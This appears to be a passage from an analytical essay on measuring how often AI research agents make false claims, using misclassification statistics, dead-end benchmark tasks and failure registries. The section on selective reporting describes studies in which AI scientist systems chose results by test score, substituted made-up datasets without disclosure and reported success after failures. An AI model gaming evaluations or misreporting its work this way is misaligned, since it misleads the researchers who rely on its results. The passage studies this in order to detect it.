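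*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had found that the test detects 94.1% of infections and wrongly flags 3.1% of uninfected people, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. But the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people, so its estimate of the false-positive rate was imprecise, and the corrected prevalence has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. An estimate of π from an agent's log would be similarly imprecise if f were estimated from only 30 dead ends.

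For Karpathy's autoresearch run, k is about 3%. If the agent gets 60% of productive changes to work and never keeps a useless one, π is 5%. If it keeps 2% of useless changes, π is 1.7%. If it keeps more than 3%, the formula gives a negative π, so the assumed error rates must be wrong. The earlier estimate of one in seven, from a similar benchmark, is therefore too high for this run.

The same formula can turn a replication rate into a share of true findings. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* starts from psychology's 36% replication rate. If replications confirm 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones, then (0.36 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 41%, of the findings were true. If they confirm only 60% of true findings, the share is 56%. A benchmark builder could have competent teams repeat a random sample of source papers, then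 use the formula to estimate how many answer keys are wrong.

### When the higher-scoring agent finds less

A low base rate can change which of two agents is better. Suppose a persistent agent has s = 0.8 and spends 10 days on any direction. A quicker agent has s = 0.5 and spends 10 days on a productive direction, but gives up on a dead end after 2. The persistent agent scores higher on a rediscovery benchmark, 80% to 50%.

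In research with dead ends, the persistent agent makes 0.8π findings for every 10 days of work. The quicker agent makes 0.5π findings per direction and spends 10π + 2(1− π) = 2 + 8π days on each. It finds more per day when

0.5π / (2 + 8π) > 0.8π / 10

which simplifies to π < 0.34 / 0.64, or about 0.53.

| Base rate π | Days per finding, persistent agent | Days per finding, quicker agent |
|---|---|---|
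| 1.00 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 0.53 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.30 | 42 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 125 | 56 |

The reversal depends on how fast the quicker agent recognises a dead end. If it needs 5 days instead of 2, it leads only when π is below 0.25. If it needs more than about 6 days, it never leads.

The example also assumes that the quicker agent spends all 10 days on each productive direction where it fails. An agent that gives up easily would probably abandon some of those early. If it left all of them after 2 days, it would average 6 days per productive direction and make a finding every 12 days, slightly faster than the persistent agent even on the benchmark's own tasks. A benchmark that divided findings by time would show this advantage even if it included no dead ends.

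The number of findings per day is the right measure only if there are many directions to try. A group with three promising ideas and a year to test them would do better with the persistent agent. The comparison also leaves out false claims, which take time to check.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Multiplying a benchmark score by π assumes that the agent would do as well on unpublished productive directions as on published ones. In the invented set of a hundred problems, laboratories tried 1,000 directions and 100 led to papers. Suppose another 100 were productive but failed because of programming errors, so that π is really 20%. The agent recovers 60 of the published findings but only 30 of the others, because it often makes the same errors as the laboratories. Its yield is 90 in 1,000, or 9%, whereas multiplying its 60% score by π gives 12%. The calculation could instead underestimate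 the yield if laboratories had dropped some easy directions because a researcher left or the money ran out.

Reweighting cannot recover f either. Two agents with s = 0.6 get the same rediscovery score even if one reports success on 5% of the directions that fail and the other on 60%. At π = 0.1, 57% of the first agent's claims of success would be true, compared with 10% of the second's.

An agent's recovery rate and false claim rate may also change with the base rate. An agent that expects most directions to fail may quit sooner and demand stronger evidence, which would lower both rates. Correcting a score with a π of 10% would then give the wrong result if the agent earned that score while assuming that every task had a solution.

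### Selective reporting by AI scientist systems

Agents that choose among their own results can have a high false claim rate without making up any results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that go from an idea to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. The researchers designed a new task so that neither system could have seen it in training. A program has to learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

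To look for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on the test data as on the training and validation data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, for a final check, so the reversal should not have affected which candidate a system chose. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

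| System and test scores | Chose the best candidate on training and validation | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| AI Scientist-v2, original | 82% | 0% |
| AI Scientist-v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

When the worst candidate had the best test score, AI Scientist-v2 chose it almost half the time. In a research direction that fails, a system like this has several chances to get a good score by luck.

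Another experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to measuring false claims directly. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 4 of 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97% and 100%. It had often replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or made-up one, and this was not always reported in its papers. It had not trained on the test data. Four in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and the models are old. Agent Laboratory exceeded the maximum only once, by one point, after using part of the data.

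More recent agents still select their results. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in InnovationEval made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection that broke the rules. Trehan and Chopra describe a related problem, in which their agents reported success after clear failures, partly because the agents relied on summary files they had written during the experiments instead of the raw logs.

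Readers of a finished paper can rarely detect selective reporting. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to audit research projects, half of which had a known fault. When the fault was selective reporting, the model caught 32% of the faulty projects from the paper alone and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

Rogan and Gladen's formula for estimating how common the fault is divides by the difference between the rates at which faulty and sound papers are flagged. That difference is 0.07 for papers alone and 0.40 with logs, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged papers would shift the estimate by about 14 points without logs and 2.5 points with them. The audit's error rates might not apply to other papers, because Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults.

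Statisticians are also working on corrections for individual results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a way to adjust a p-value for the choices an agent made while analysing the data. It warns that although agents are sometimes cautious without being told to be, this caution offers no statistical guarantee.

### Questions whose right answer is "no"

To measure f, a test needs questions on which any claim of success is false. Several recent tests in other sciences include them.

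*CONFIRM* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 489 claims about brain imaging. For 150 of them, the builders deliberately gave the analysis a serious flaw, such as running many tests and reporting a significant one without correcting for the number of tests. The agent should withhold these claims, so the share of them it reports is a kind of false claim rate. With 150 cases, a measured rate of 30% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. However, a flawed analysis can concern a real effect, so this rate measures carelessness with evidence, not how an agent behaves when a research direction fails.

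In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data files for 18 answerable questions about gene activity in single cells. In one version they made the questions unanswerable by removing the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. In another they changed the data to support a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

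Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% without any data. In just 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it changed. One agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, was missing from the dataset, but still answered PECAM1. On ten of the tasks, agents followed the changed evidence 93% of the time when Zhang and Li hid the gene names, compared with 58% when the names were visible, which suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding the data.

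The same method would work in machine learning. A builder could take a rediscovery task about prompts and replace the model's answers with ones that don't show the published effect. This takes little effort, and the builder knows for certain that the direction is a dead end. However, an agent may notice the edit. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents used a file name left inside a compressed file to work out what had changed.

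Other tests allow null answers but don't guarantee that many questions have one. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes P-Bench, in which an agent chooses a statistical test and decides whether to reject the hypothesis of no effect. P-Bench takes its answer keys from sources such as leading journals, where publication bias makes null results scarcer. *TruthInsightBench* gives as much credit for a well-supported null result as for a positive one, which removes one reason to exaggerate.

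Language models may do worse when the correct answer is a null result. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), models proposed hypotheses of no effect much less often than human researchers did. These hypotheses are predictions rather than reported results, so their frequency doesn't give f, but an agent that seldom considers a null result may also be slow to accept one.

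Another option is to check an agent's claims afterwards. *When AI Does Science* (2025) compared three radiation biology findings by KOSMOS, an AI system, with what random sets of genes would produce. One finding held up, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. Three claims are too few to estimate a rate. Such checks also measure the share of claims that are true, and calculating f from that share requires knowing π and s.

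### Where real dead ends could come from

Builders need real attempts by people or agents to learn how often research fails and what natural dead ends look like, because edited data cannot show either.

| Source | Main cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned projects | Researchers' time to reconstruct old work | Groups choose which failures to share, and often stopped for other reasons |
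| Rejected submissions | Little, where a conference publishes its reviews | Authors thought the work good enough to submit, and reviewers may reject sound ideas |
| Registered studies | Years of waiting and following up | Researchers may not register their vaguest or riskiest ideas |
| Full agent logs | Little to collect, more to rerun | Agents choose the directions, and often carry them out badly |
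| Failed replications | A large repeat of each study | Every idea first appeared in print as a success |

Abandoned projects are closest to what rediscovery benchmarks leave out, and their records can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 chemistry study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained partly on unpublished failed experiments picked better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. But an old notebook rarely shows whether a project failed because of the idea or its execution. Confirming that 100 ideas fail would take more than 10,000 hours at the 103 hours per idea in the study by Si and colleagues.

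Skipping that confirmation distorts f. Suppose a share e of the supposed dead ends are really productive directions that someone carried out badly. The agent then succeeds on some of them, and the benchmark counts those successes as false claims:

measured f = (1 − e)f + es

If e is 15%, s is 0.6 and the true f is 0.10, the measured f is 0.175, which makes the agent look almost twice as unreliable as it is. A builder can estimate e by checking whether a random sample of the dead ends actually fail, and then solve for the true f.

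Rejected submissions have the same problem in a milder form, because their code and results are often available, which makes checking cheaper.

Registration gives a full count of what researchers set out to do. Andrews and Kasy point out that a registry can show an unpublished study exists without showing its result. Suppose researchers register 200 questions and publish 40 successes and 5 failures. The true success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all 155 missing studies failed, to 97.5%, if they all succeeded. Following up a random 50 of the missing studies would narrow the range with far less work than tracing all 155.

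Medicine already has such registries. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes taking 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov and having language models estimate each trial's chance of success using only what was known at its start. More than 90% of drug candidates that enter trials fail to win approval, so a model biased by the optimism of published papers should give estimates that are noticeably too high.

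Bisht and colleagues want a central registry for every hypothesis that an AI system generates. But registration is easier to evade for computer experiments. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that anyone can run a released language model immediately, as often as they like, and then register the analysis that worked. It proposes registering an analysis for a model that has not yet been released.

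Agent logs avoid that problem if the software records every run automatically. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require these logs with any AI-written paper. But an agent's failures reflect its choice of directions and its bugs, so they need the same confirmation as human failures.

Failed replications provide unusually strong evidence that an idea is wrong. Chauhan cites ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early papers supported it, but a large study in several laboratories found little sign of the effect. A task built from such a case would test whether an agent relies on its data or the older literature. A model's training data may also include reports of the failure, in which case contamination would make f look too low.

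### Scoring a benchmark that contains dead ends

A mixed benchmark does not need to match the real base rate. If π is 10%, matching it would require 900 dead ends for 100 productive directions. A builder could instead use equal numbers of each, measure s and f separately, and put them into the formulas with whatever π applies. Estimating an f of 0.3 to within five percentage points takes about 320 dead ends, while 100 would give a margin of nine points.

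Agents that learn that the numbers are equal may persist longer than they would in ordinary research. Builders could state a base rate in the instructions and vary it between runs to see how much s and f change.

Benchmark designers also have to decide how to reward an agent for stopping. Wang and colleagues' *Act As a Real Researcher* includes a task in which five rounds of adjusting a model's settings have failed and its training has levelled off. The agent should recognise the dead end and try something else. Quitting is always right on that task, so an agent that quits everything would pass. It would also get full marks on every dead end in a benchmark that mixed dead ends with directions that work, if stopping early earned separate credit.

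If a score counts true findings per day or per dollar and deducts for false claims, an agent that quits everything scores zero, while one that recognises dead ends quickly has more time for other directions. This works only if agents can move on to another task when they stop, and can finish without claiming a result. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a test of whether a research system should continue, revise or end a direction given the evidence so far, which is closer to the decision that matters here.

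### Shared records of failed attempts

If agents shared their failures, others could skip known dead ends. The danger is that they would also skip good directions that someone handled badly. Diagnostic testing has a formula for this too, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives as the negative predictive value. In the terms used here,

share of reported failures that are dead ends = (1 − π)(1 − f) / ((1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s))

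At π = 0.1, the agent with s = 0.6 and f = 0.3 would report 670 failures in 1,000 directions. Of these, 630 (94%) are dead ends. The other 40 are productive and make up two-fifths of all the productive directions. Nobody would try them again if everyone trusted the record. At π = 0.5, 36% of the reported failures would be productive directions.

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tries to reduce this risk by recording why an attempt failed. A separate agent reads the code and output and writes a short record. The agent has to identify whether the fault lay in the implementation, the method or, in some cases, the hypothesis. It also records how widely the failure applies and whether others should retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. Before its next experiment, a research agent must accept or reject each record and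 give a reason.

An agent passed 31.6% of a set of scientific programming tasks on its first attempt, and the same share when it simply tried again. With one failure record, it passed 36.8%. With a record distilled from three failed rounds, it passed 47.4%, compared with 44.7% when it saw the raw output of three rounds. These percentages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks, which would make the last difference a single task.

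Wang also built a bank of 58 records, 43 of them failures, from experiments on equations for interacting waves. On three new problems about the same equations, agents solved none without the bank, one with only its successes, and all three with only its failures. On four problems about a different pair of equations, agents solved two with the bank and none without it. Seven problems are too few to estimate the benefit, and Wang describes the work as a first step.
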